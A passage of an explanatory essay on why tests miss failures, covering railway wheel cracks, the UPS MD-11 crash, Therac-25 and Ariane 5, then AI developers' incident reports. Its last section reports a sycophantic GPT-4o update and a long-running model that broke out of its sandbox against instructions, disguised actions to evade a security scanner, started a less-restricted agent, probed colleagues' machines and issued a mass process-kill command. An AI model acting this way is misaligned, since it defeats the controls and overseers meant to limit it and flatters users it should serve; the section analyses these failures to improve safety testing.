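The wagon had been through regular maintenance. The industry's guidelines required a workshop to take each pair of wheels off the wagon after 660,000 km or eight years, whichever came first, and test them with ultrasound. The Gotthard wheel had run only about 173,000 km since its last overhaul, roughly a quarter of the permitted distance. The ultrasonic test measures an average stress within the rim. The investigators compared it with X-ray measurements and found that it gave only a limited indication of the stress at the tread, where the cracks start.

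The other checks were no better at finding the danger. The paint on the wheel showed no sign of overheating. Swiss trackside equipment could not detect a cracked wheel, and inspectors could see a crack on a train in service only if it was large and in the visible part of the wheel, according to *Safety recommendation no. 183* (2023) from STSB (the English abbreviation for SUST).

SUST attributed these weaknesses to a maintenance practice that dated from the time of cast-iron blocks and that nobody had adapted when composite blocks arrived. As a result, the check could not reliably detect the hazard, and the interval was too long for it. Germany's Deutsche Bahn, which had converted about 60,000 wagons to composite blocks, disagreed. According to heise online, it said the rules for using and maintaining wheels had been "continuously adapted throughout Europe".

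Composite blocks do not fully explain the cracks either. ERA's *JNS Normal Procedure "Accident Gotthard base tunnel"* (2026), the latest report of the new task force, notes that rims have cracked with all types of brake block. Composite blocks may well make cracks more common, but measuring by how much would require the number of cracks per kilometre for each type of block. SUST recommended a study of how composite blocks affect the heat load on wheels.

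### Deciding which wheels are alike

After the accident, the task force had to decide which other wheels might crack like the BA 004. ERA admits that, with present knowledge and methods, no one can explain from first principles why some wheel types crack more often than others. So the task force looked at the types with reported cracks and listed what they had in common with the BA 004.

The scheme covers freight wheels that are 920 mm across when new, brake only on the tread, and carry an axle load of at least 22.5 tonnes. Such a wheel counts as comparable if it meets all four of these conditions:

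- The curves where the rim joins the web resemble those of the BA 004.
- The web meets the rim near its middle.
- The permitted thickness of the web near the rim is between 20 and 22 mm.
- When the wheel is fully worn, the cross-section of the rim is smaller than 0.23 square decimetres.

The task force had identified five comparable types by July 2024, including the BA 390, and had added a sixth, the BA 005, by December 2025. The BA 005's axle load of 20 tonnes is too low to meet the scheme's rule, but the task force included it because it has the same shape as the BA 004. Including it seems sensible, and shows that the scheme depends on judgement.

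Such a scheme may include wheels that would never crack. More seriously, it may miss wheels that would, because a wheel that does not meet one condition counts as not comparable, even though the task force could not say how much each condition matters. For example, a wheel with a 23 mm web would be exempt from the special measures, but no theory shows that the extra millimetre makes it safe. As with the railway "reference systems" described earlier, the comparison covers only the features that someone has thought to compare.

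According to ERA, the BA 004 meets the limits on internal stress in EN 13979-1, the European standard for wheel designs, both when new and when worn. But this did not settle whether the wheel could withstand the heat of braking, which also depends on the brake block. Composite blocks heat a wheel more than cast-iron blocks do, and less evenly, so passing a test with cast-iron blocks does not show that the wheel can withstand braking with composite ones.

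This is probably why ERA wants restrictions on wheels whose makers did not test them with composite blocks. Manufacturers should check that the certificates state the restriction, and nobody should treat these wheels as thermostable on wagons with composite blocks. A white stripe lets staff recognise thermostable wheels quickly, but by August 2026 owners had not finished removing the stripes from BA 004 wheels and comparable types. A worker dealing with an overheated wheel could therefore still mistake it for a thermostable one.

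The task force also reduced its reliance on the list of types. Under the August 2026 measures, maintenance companies must inspect the full circumference of all 920 mm tread-braked wheels, at intervals ranging from 300,000 km for the thickest rims to 50,000 km for the thinnest. A BA 004 wheel with a diameter of 862 mm has a rim about 26 mm thick and, at the usual width of 135 mm, a cross-section of about 0.35 square decimetres, which puts it in the 50,000 km group. If the BA 390 has similar dimensions, the Gotthard wheel would have had three inspections in its last 173,000 km.

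Three inspections would not necessarily have found the crack. ERA acknowledges that visual checks and hammer tests, in which a worker taps the wheel and listens for a change in sound, cannot reliably detect all damage. All three inspectors will miss a hidden crack for the same reason, so repeated inspections help less than they would if their chances of finding it were independent. With independent 50% chances, for example, three inspections would find the crack seven times in eight.

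### The dispute over Swiss rules

SUST had asked ERA to require maintenance companies to apply stricter rules to all wheels with composite blocks. ERA replied that the railway companies were the right recipients and passed the recommendations to the task force. SBB Cargo, the Swiss freight operator, announced that it would stop carrying wagons with composite blocks as soon as possible and not resume until ERA and the Swiss regulator adopted effective measures. According to heise online, SBB Cargo runs only about half of the freight trains that cross the Alps.

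Without waiting for the task force, the Swiss regulator, the Federal Office of Transport (BAV), published national rules in September 2025. They covered thermostability, minimum diameter, hammer tests and regular inspection of the entire wheel, and were to take effect on 1 January 2026. Regulators in other countries considered rules of their own, and ERA feared that these would disrupt freight traffic further. In October the BAV postponed the rule on inspecting the entire wheel by a year.

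Railway Gazette reported that shipping and logistics companies then sued the BAV, and a court in St Gallen temporarily blocked the changes. The BAV had until 24 January 2026 to respond. The International Union of Wagon Keepers argued that Europe already had suitable rules and that companies needed to apply them consistently. This argument fits the owners' delay in removing the white stripes, but it fits the accident less well because the rules in force in 2023 did not cover the wheel that broke.

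The BAV had told ERA that it would withdraw its rules once a joint approach was effective enough. The task force adopted three of the four Swiss rules in December 2025 and the fourth in the version of 7 August 2026, and ERA describes the resulting measures as applying in Switzerland too. These are formally recommendations, and a company can still comply by using other measures if it shows, by the EU risk-assessment method described earlier, that they are at least as safe.

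### UPS Flight 2976, 2025: two lugs and one bearing

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane rose about 30 feet and crashed just beyond the airport, killing three crew members and twelve people on the ground. It was an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10. McDonnell Douglas designed both models, and Boeing took over the company in 1997.

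The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described fatigue cracks in the engine mount in a preliminary report. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026 added laboratory results on the mount's bearing but did not give a cause. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) summarises testimony and company documents from a public hearing in May. The testimony is not an NTSB finding, and the board usually takes more than a year to issue its final report.

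A structure called a pylon attaches each engine to the wing. The pylon has two lugs at its rear, thick metal pieces with a hole through each. The holes line up and hold a single bearing, a steel ball inside a ring called the race. A bolt through the ball fastens the lugs to the wing, and the bearing spreads the load across both.

Investigators found the race in two pieces. Fatigue cracks had started all the way round its inner surface, at the edge of a grease groove, and covered about 75% of the broken surface. Both lugs had also broken. According to the hearing evidence, a broken race can shift the load on the lugs, which may then bend or crack.

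Boeing knew the race could crack, but had concluded from its analysis that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine on. Designers often rely on a backup part like this, which is sound if the two parts fail independently. Then, if each lug had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both would fail in only one case in a million. The calculation does not apply when one broken bearing can damage both lugs, because the second lug may already be weak when the first breaks.

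The first known report of a broken MD-11 bearing race reached Boeing in 2002. The forward lug was bent, and Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the mount at the next heavy maintenance. In September 2007, a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to grind out, so Boeing recommended replacing the mount.

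Boeing's internal safety board nevertheless decided that the problem was "not a safety issue". It told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a lug crack would hardly grow, that one lug could hold the load, and that existing inspections would find any problem. Mechanics inspected the mount every 30 months, alternating between a general visual inspection and a detailed one. An FAA adviser testified that the formal review had never included the fact that a lug had actually cracked, and that the decision might well have been different if it had.

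The rating determined how Boeing passed on the information. Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new design in a 2008 service letter, which it updated in 2011. Airlines do not have to follow such letters. Neither version mentioned damage to the lugs, and airlines could still install the old design. UPS updated its maintenance manual after the 2008 letter and decided the 2011 update required no further action. Mechanics at the company that maintained its MD-11s told investigators they did not know of the 2011 update, according to Insurance Journal.

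After 2007 Boeing also told inspectors to look for pieces of the race sticking out of the lugs. This can reveal a race that has already split and moved, but a crack inside a lug's hole, behind the race, would be much harder to see. Finding such cracks early would depend more on special inspections with instruments, which were not due until an aircraft had made 19,900 flights.

In 2014 Boeing asked to raise the threshold for these inspections on 104 important parts of the MD-11, including the lugs. It supported the request with a calculation of fatigue life from the aircraft's certification, and the FAA agreed to a threshold of 29,260 flights. This was nearly five times the age at which the lug had cracked in 2007.

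The change probably affected the aircraft that crashed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A part that broke on a UPS plane that crashed in Kentucky* (2026) reports that its mount was last examined closely in October 2021 and that the next detailed inspection was about 7,000 flights away. If this was the inspection due at 29,260 flights, the aircraft had made roughly 22,000 and had already passed the old threshold. An instrument check at 19,900 flights might have found a crack if one had formed by then, but investigators had not established when the cracks in the lugs began.

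McDonnell Douglas may also have warned of the problem much earlier, when the DC-10 was the model in service. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the FAA and NTSB, told reporters that the company issued a bulletin in 1980 that treated failures of the race as a "safety of flight condition". His account still needs to be confirmed against the bulletin itself. If he is right, the hazard was not new to the MD-11, and part of the fault was a failure to carry over a warning from the older aircraft. An engineer who started from the DC-10's records would then have been better informed than one who started afresh.

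Based on the hearing evidence, the main failure was that Boeing found the fault but rated it as less serious than it was. The later failures largely followed from that. Inspections with instruments started too late, and the warning UPS received did not mention the damage to the lugs.

### What accident reports cannot show

The crash made the importance of the 2007 crack easy to see. Boeing now submits about 4,000 safety reports a year to the FAA, and between 50 and 100 of them lead to mandatory orders. A reviewer who assumed that no report needed an order would be right about 98% of the time. The 2007 report deserved more attention than most because it concerned a crack in a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft. But the hearing could not show how the evidence looked to a reviewer with thousands of other reports to consider.

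Accident reports also cannot show whether inherited procedures are worse than new ones. Suppose 95% of train wheels have inherited maintenance rules. If inheritance makes no difference to safety, about 95% of broken wheels will have inherited rules too, simply because nearly all wheels do. A fair comparison would need the accident rate for wheels with rules written specifically for them, and there may be too few such wheels to measure it.

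Investigators often don't know even how many of the parts are in use. STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 184* (2023) notes that when the BA 390 wheel broke, the Swiss investigators did not know how many axles of that type were running in the country. Among 74 reported cases of cracked or broken wheels, workers had discovered ten through a break or a visible crack, and all ten wheels measured 880 mm or less in diameter. This suggests that wheels worn to a smaller diameter are more dangerous, but estimating how much more would require knowing what share of all wheels are this small.

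In the other 64 cases, workshop tests apparently found the cracks before the wheels broke, so the inherited procedures worked. However, 64 out of 74 is not their success rate, because the count excludes cracks that nobody has found.

Measuring how often a procedure works requires examining parts whether or not they show signs of trouble. UPS came close to this after the crash, when it inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three. With so few aircraft, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share with broken races runs from about 2% to 30%. Some of the races may also have broken since their last inspection, in which case the next one might have found them.

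## Accident investigations of reused software

The wheels and engine mounts in the last three accidents had weakened with use. Software doesn't weaken, and given the same inputs and timing, a program will do today what it did ten years ago. But it can fail when it is moved to a different machine. Engineers assumed that programs with good records would be safe in a new radiotherapy machine and a new rocket, and in both cases the old code failed.

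### Therac-25, 1985–1987: old software without the old interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. There was no official investigation, so the fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which was pieced together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could learn little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software.

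AECL and a French company, CGR, had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to older CGR designs. The computer only added convenience; the machines could run without it and kept their hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks.

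One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code begun in 1972. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment, although its quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of this until after the accidents. It is unclear how much of the final program was reused. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that much of it had run on the Therac-20, while the 1993 article traces it mainly to the Therac-6.

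The interlocks protected against a hazard in any machine that offers both X-ray and electron treatment. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that X-ray treatment needs an electron beam with about 100 times the current of electron treatment, because the beam must strike a target and then pass through a filter that absorbs much of it. A turntable moves the target and filter into the beam for X-rays, and moves magnets that spread the beam into place for electrons. A third position holds a mirror that operators use to align the patient with the beam off. If the machine fires at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient receives a far stronger beam than intended.

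### How a typing correction caused an overdose

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about eight seconds. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the program did:

1. One part of the program read the "x", looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
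2. It should have watched for corrections during that time, but a coding error turned off the check after the first of several short delays, so it missed the "e".
3. Another part, running at the same time, read the "e" and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
4. Nothing in the program compared the beam settings with the turntable position, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed its detectors. She was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after this accident, the same operator made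 and corrected the same typing mistake with a second patient, who died within a month.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction after the first accident. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and found that it appeared only when someone edited quickly, so a slow, careful tester would have missed it.

### What the interlocks had hidden

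The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week when new students started using it, then ran for months without trouble. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he found that certain ways of editing the entries blew the fuses, and traced this to the same bug. Leveson and Turner explain that independent circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

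The Therac-20's injury record therefore provided no evidence about this fault, because the record would have been equally clean with or without the fault. The blown fuses were evidence, but only to someone who counted them as failures and asked what had caused them. Schäbe and Braband's requirement that users observe and record every failure matters here because users can easily leave out a failure that an interlock has made harmless.

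### What the safety analysis left out

AECL had analysed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. AECL explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors from the analysis, on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. It assumed that computer errors come from faulty components or random disturbances such as alpha particles.

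It also assumed, correctly, that software does not wear out. But a software fault is present from the first day and stays until someone changes the code.

The fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, with no justification for either figure. AECL later told users it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, which its manager then clarified as "2,700 hours of use". Even if the software had run all that time without a dangerous failure, the 3/t rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 900 hours.

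AECL's engineers also looked for a hardware fault when the accidents began. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, they suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. They could not make it fail, but they redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the overdose. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. The hospital's staff did not believe the machine could have caused them, partly because of AECL's figure.

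The last accident, again at Yakima, came from a different software fault. The program was supposed to check the turntable whenever a certain variable was not zero. A setup routine kept the variable above zero by adding one to it on each pass, but the variable could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications of the overdose.

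This fault was systematic, but it would have looked random to anyone who did not know about the counter. Testers who pressed the button at random moments would have needed at least 766 attempts to have a 95% chance of hitting the 256th pass. Leveson and Turner add that engineers can always attribute a software error like this to a brief hardware failure, because the software interacts with the world only through sensors and motors, which might have malfunctioned.

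### Ariane 5 Flight 501, 1996: a number too large for sixteen bits

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to software reused from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One of its functions was to align the sensors before launch, which is useful only while the rocket is still. On Ariane 4 the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch crew could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature,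 but the developers kept it for "commonality" with Ariane 4. Lions presumes that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a value that the alignment software calculated from the rocket's motion rose with it.
2. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be enormous, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value was too large to convert.
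3. The failed conversion raised an exception, a signal that the processor could not carry out an instruction. The specification required a unit to report any exception and shut down, so the backup unit shut down.
4. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason, and the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
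6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment function was due to switch off about ten seconds after the failure. An Ariane 4 could not have reached the limit before the function stopped, so no number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the fault. If the value rose steadily and in proportion to velocity, Ariane 4 would have needed about 150 seconds to reach the limit, long after the function had stopped.

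The developers had known that such a conversion could fail, and had analysed the code and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but Lions found no evidence that they had used any trajectory data to check this. They had found the fault but rated it too mild. They did not explain the decision in the source code, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble questioning it.

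### The two tests that would have exposed the fault

The supplier could have tested the unit by itself on a turntable that imitated the rocket's rotation, while feeding it artificial acceleration signals based on Ariane 5's predicted flight. Lions is confident that this would have exposed the failure. The supplier did not run the test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. It did test the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need.

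The other opportunity came when engineers simulated complete flights on the ground. They ran many of these simulations with real equipment, but replaced both inertial reference units with software models. A model built to give correct measurements will keep giving them in conditions that would shut down the real unit.

The original test plan included the real units, but they were dropped in 1992 for four reasons. The units already counted as fully qualified. The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to judge the navigation software. Real units could not imitate equipment failures on demand. Connecting the units to the simulator would also have been complicated, because the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid, but thinks a less precise test of the whole system would have been better than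 none. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the unit's software on a computer with the real trajectory.

### Why the backup unit failed too

A duplicate is good protection against random failures if the two units fail independently, as in the earlier calculation for the MD-11's engine lugs.

Now suppose that the units run the same software, and that q is the chance that a flight produces an input the software cannot handle. Such an input stops both units, so if each unit also has an independent chance p of a random breakdown, the chance of losing both is:

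q + (1 − q)p²

If each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hardware failure, and the software they share has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in both, the chance of losing both units is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the software. Even ten units running the same software would barely change that figure. On an Ariane 5 following its planned trajectory, the software was certain to fail.

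The two units on Ariane 5 measured the same motion and ran the same instructions, so they reached the same limit at almost the same moment. Neither unit damaged the other, whereas one broken bearing on the MD-11 could damage both lugs.

The shutdown rule made matters worse. Lions attributes it to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Turning off the faulty unit and using the spare makes sense if an exception means that a component has broken, but here the rule turned off two healthy units because of an exception in a calculation the flight no longer needed. The inquiry board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates.

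The Therac-20 had protective circuits that did not run the software, so a fault in the code could not disable them. A second computer with a copy of the program would have been a less useful backup because it would have had the same turntable error.

### An assumption about the surroundings

In both cases the old code did what it had always done. It had been safe because of conditions outside the code, and nobody checked whether those conditions still held. The Ariane software relied on one of its inputs, horizontal velocity, staying low while the alignment function was running. The Therac software relied on a circuit to block its output when it commanded a dangerous combination of settings.

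Because a program has a finite list of variables, engineers can look for these assumptions by checking what values each variable can take in the new system. The inquiry board recommended this for all of Ariane 5's flight software. The method has an advantage over the railway "list of deviations" because it does not require anyone to suspect a particular hazard first. However, it requires data from the new system, which the Ariane developers had agreed to leave out.

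An assumption about protective hardware is harder to find by reading code, because no variable represents it. No line in the Therac-20 software stated that a fuse would blow if the software made a mistake. To find the assumption, someone at AECL would have had to go through each interlock the company planned to remove and ask what it had been preventing. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software alone.

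### Whether reuse caused the accidents

Reuse was one of several conditions for the Ariane 5 accident, and removing any of them might have prevented it. The alignment function is the best example for the view that AECL and the Ariane developers should have written new software, since the rocket would probably have survived if someone had deleted that function. But the rocket would probably also have survived if the developers had protected the conversion, let the units keep running after an exception, or tested them with the right trajectory.

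For the Therac-25, the missing interlocks seem more important than the old code. The Therac-20 ran code with the same fault and hurt nobody. If AECL had written an entirely new program and still left out the interlocks, patients would have been exposed to any faults in it. It is also unknown whether the counter that failed at Yakima was inherited or new.

A rewrite would almost certainly have contained some faults. According to *Medical Devices*, one of AECL's own additions to the software contributed to several of the accidents. Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so before installing the first machine AECL let them copy data by pressing the return key.

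Leveson and Turner (1993) think that rewriting a program to make its design clean and simple may be safer in many cases. AECL disagreed. *Safety Analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the article, quotes the company's later analysis, which did not find a full rewrite "necessary or advisable". An outside consultant had inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection and found no path that would make it fail, but could not be highly confident in such complex code. AECL therefore added interlocks independent of the computer. This seems a sensible compromise, because an interlock can stop an overdose even if nobody knows which line of code caused it. Neither side had data comparing accidents in rewritten and reused programs.

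Rewriting also does little good if the new program follows the same incomplete specification. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson claims that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, but she gives no figures. The claim fits Ariane better than the Therac-25, whose coding errors she and Turner had called "fairly unique". A new team given Ariane 5's specification, which omitted the trajectory, could have made the same assumption about horizontal velocity.

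Both investigations also blame management. AECL had no working system for following up reports of accidents. The physicist at Tyler said AECL told him in March 1986 that it knew of no overdoses. It had known about Hamilton for months. Canada's radiation regulator asked in November 1985 for an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL had still not installed one in January 1987, when the turntable at Yakima was in the wrong position. On Ariane 5, many partners and outside experts reviewed the design without noticing that the tests could not reveal the software's limits. Lions asked that future reviewers consider the substance of an argument instead of only confirming that someone had made a check.

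Reuse was still partly to blame, mainly because it gave people a reason to check less. AECL left programming errors out of its fault tree partly because of earlier use in the field. On Ariane 5, Lions saw a definite risk in assuming that a unit was validated for the new rocket because it had been qualified on its own or used on Ariane 4. The engineers could have kept the old code and run the missing flight simulation for far less than a rewrite would have cost.

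## AI developers' reports of failures their tests missed

Outsiders wrote the main accounts of the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 accidents, but most of what the public knows about AI model failures that tests missed comes from the companies that built the models. Their accounts often explain in detail how the tests worked but rarely give figures for how often the model failed.

### GPT-4o, 2025: an update that flattered users

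In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

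The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

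An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favours the frank answer when w is below 0.375 and the flattering one when w is above 0.375. Both signals are reasonable, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a modest change in the weights can change which answer training favours. OpenAI does not give the real weights.

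The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they made the model more sycophantic.

### How the review approved the update

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally showed good results. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause, but flattery harms users who have no bad intentions.

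OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the hazard for some time and its written guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had yet turned that work into a release test. In the classification used earlier for car inspections, this was a case where no check existed.

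The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of vague misgivings. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to earn. Users would probably have rated the model well whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering. If good ratings were equally likely in both cases, the result would score zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. The staff's misgivings came from a different source, so they deserved more weight than their vagueness suggested.

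The testers' unease is easier to recognize as a warning in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If they were usually uneasy about something, ignoring them again would have looked reasonable.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see from users' reactions that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

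OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI attributed the failure partly to a change in how people used ChatGPT. They were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI had not updated its review process to account for this. Flattery does little harm when someone shares a poem, but it is more dangerous when someone asks whether to leave a marriage.

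Willison (2025), a software blogger, called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account explains the decisions well, but it omits test scores, the number of users and testers, and any estimate of how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed.

### A model built to keep working

In 2026, OpenAI's staff began using a long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then behaved in ways that the existing evaluations, intended for models doing shorter tasks, had not captured. This is a more direct example of old tests applied to a new type of system than GPT-4o's update, which left GPT-4o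 the same type of system.

OpenAI runs such models in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to block access to outside systems. The most visible difference was that the new model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user. The new model also sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one internal evaluation at OpenAI, a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit results to a public website. The sandbox blocked the submission, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and published its entry. Earlier models had given up at this step.

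The earlier models' good behaviour had therefore said little about the strength of the sandbox, because they had hardly tested it. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A model that stops after three attempts escapes the sandbox about 0.3% of the time, while one that makes 1,000 attempts escapes about 63% of the time. A real model can also learn from its failed attempts, so later ones may be more likely to succeed. Like the unprotected number conversion on Ariane 5, the sandbox was safe only while one input stayed small, in this case the number of attempts.

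Another difference was that the model worked through long sequences of actions, while many safety controls check actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In one case, OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem, and the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately. It tried to obtain them, but a security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised its actions so that the scanner no longer recognised them.

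The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner. Anyone who read the whole record could have seen the problem, but the scanner checked for a particular sign of danger and no longer detected it.

Making a single-action check stricter is a poor fix for long tasks. If the check wrongly stopped 1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt a session of 2,000 actions about twenty times. People who get that many false alarms tend to approve the next request without reading it. The check would also still miss a harmful sequence made of ordinary steps.

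OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. A short evaluation mostly measures whether a model follows instructions it has just received. OpenAI gives no rate for the problem, but suppose a model has a 2% chance each hour of losing track of a restriction. The chance that it still follows the restriction is 98% after one hour but only about 38% (0.98⁴⁸) after 48 hours. OpenAI attributes the weakness to its "models" in general, so older ones may have had it too but rarely run long enough for it to matter.

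These differences can reinforce each other. A model that has lost track of a restriction may keep trying to get past the barrier that enforces it, taking steps that each look acceptable. Tests that check memory, persistence and single actions separately could miss this combination.

### The pause and the new tests

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these and similar incidents. It turned the failures staff observed into new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to evade a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

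According to OpenAI, models that did better on the incident-derived evaluations also behaved more safely in actual use. If true, this is valuable, because an evaluation is useful only if its results carry over to real use. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the training, monitoring and user controls in the same period, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

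To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low in severity. It gives three examples:

- The model started a second agent with fewer restrictions than the job required.
- It explored other running machines for no good reason, and tried without success to enter some that belonged to other employees.
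- It issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

The last example did no harm because of the timeout. If OpenAI rated it by its result rather than by what the command would have done, the rating may be too mild. Boeing's rating of the cracked engine lug in 2007 shows how much can depend on such a judgement.

A small replay also leaves a lot of uncertainty, and OpenAI does not say how many cases it replayed. If it had replayed 20 serious cases and the safeguards had caught them all, they could still miss up to about 15% of such cases by the 3/n rule. OpenAI notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same action, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay without incident might therefore mean that the model never tried the action.

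Even a large replay would cover only failures that someone had already noticed. If engineers designed the monitor with those incidents in mind, its success on them is weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of failure. Similarly, the diesel buses' incident files contained no information about battery fires.

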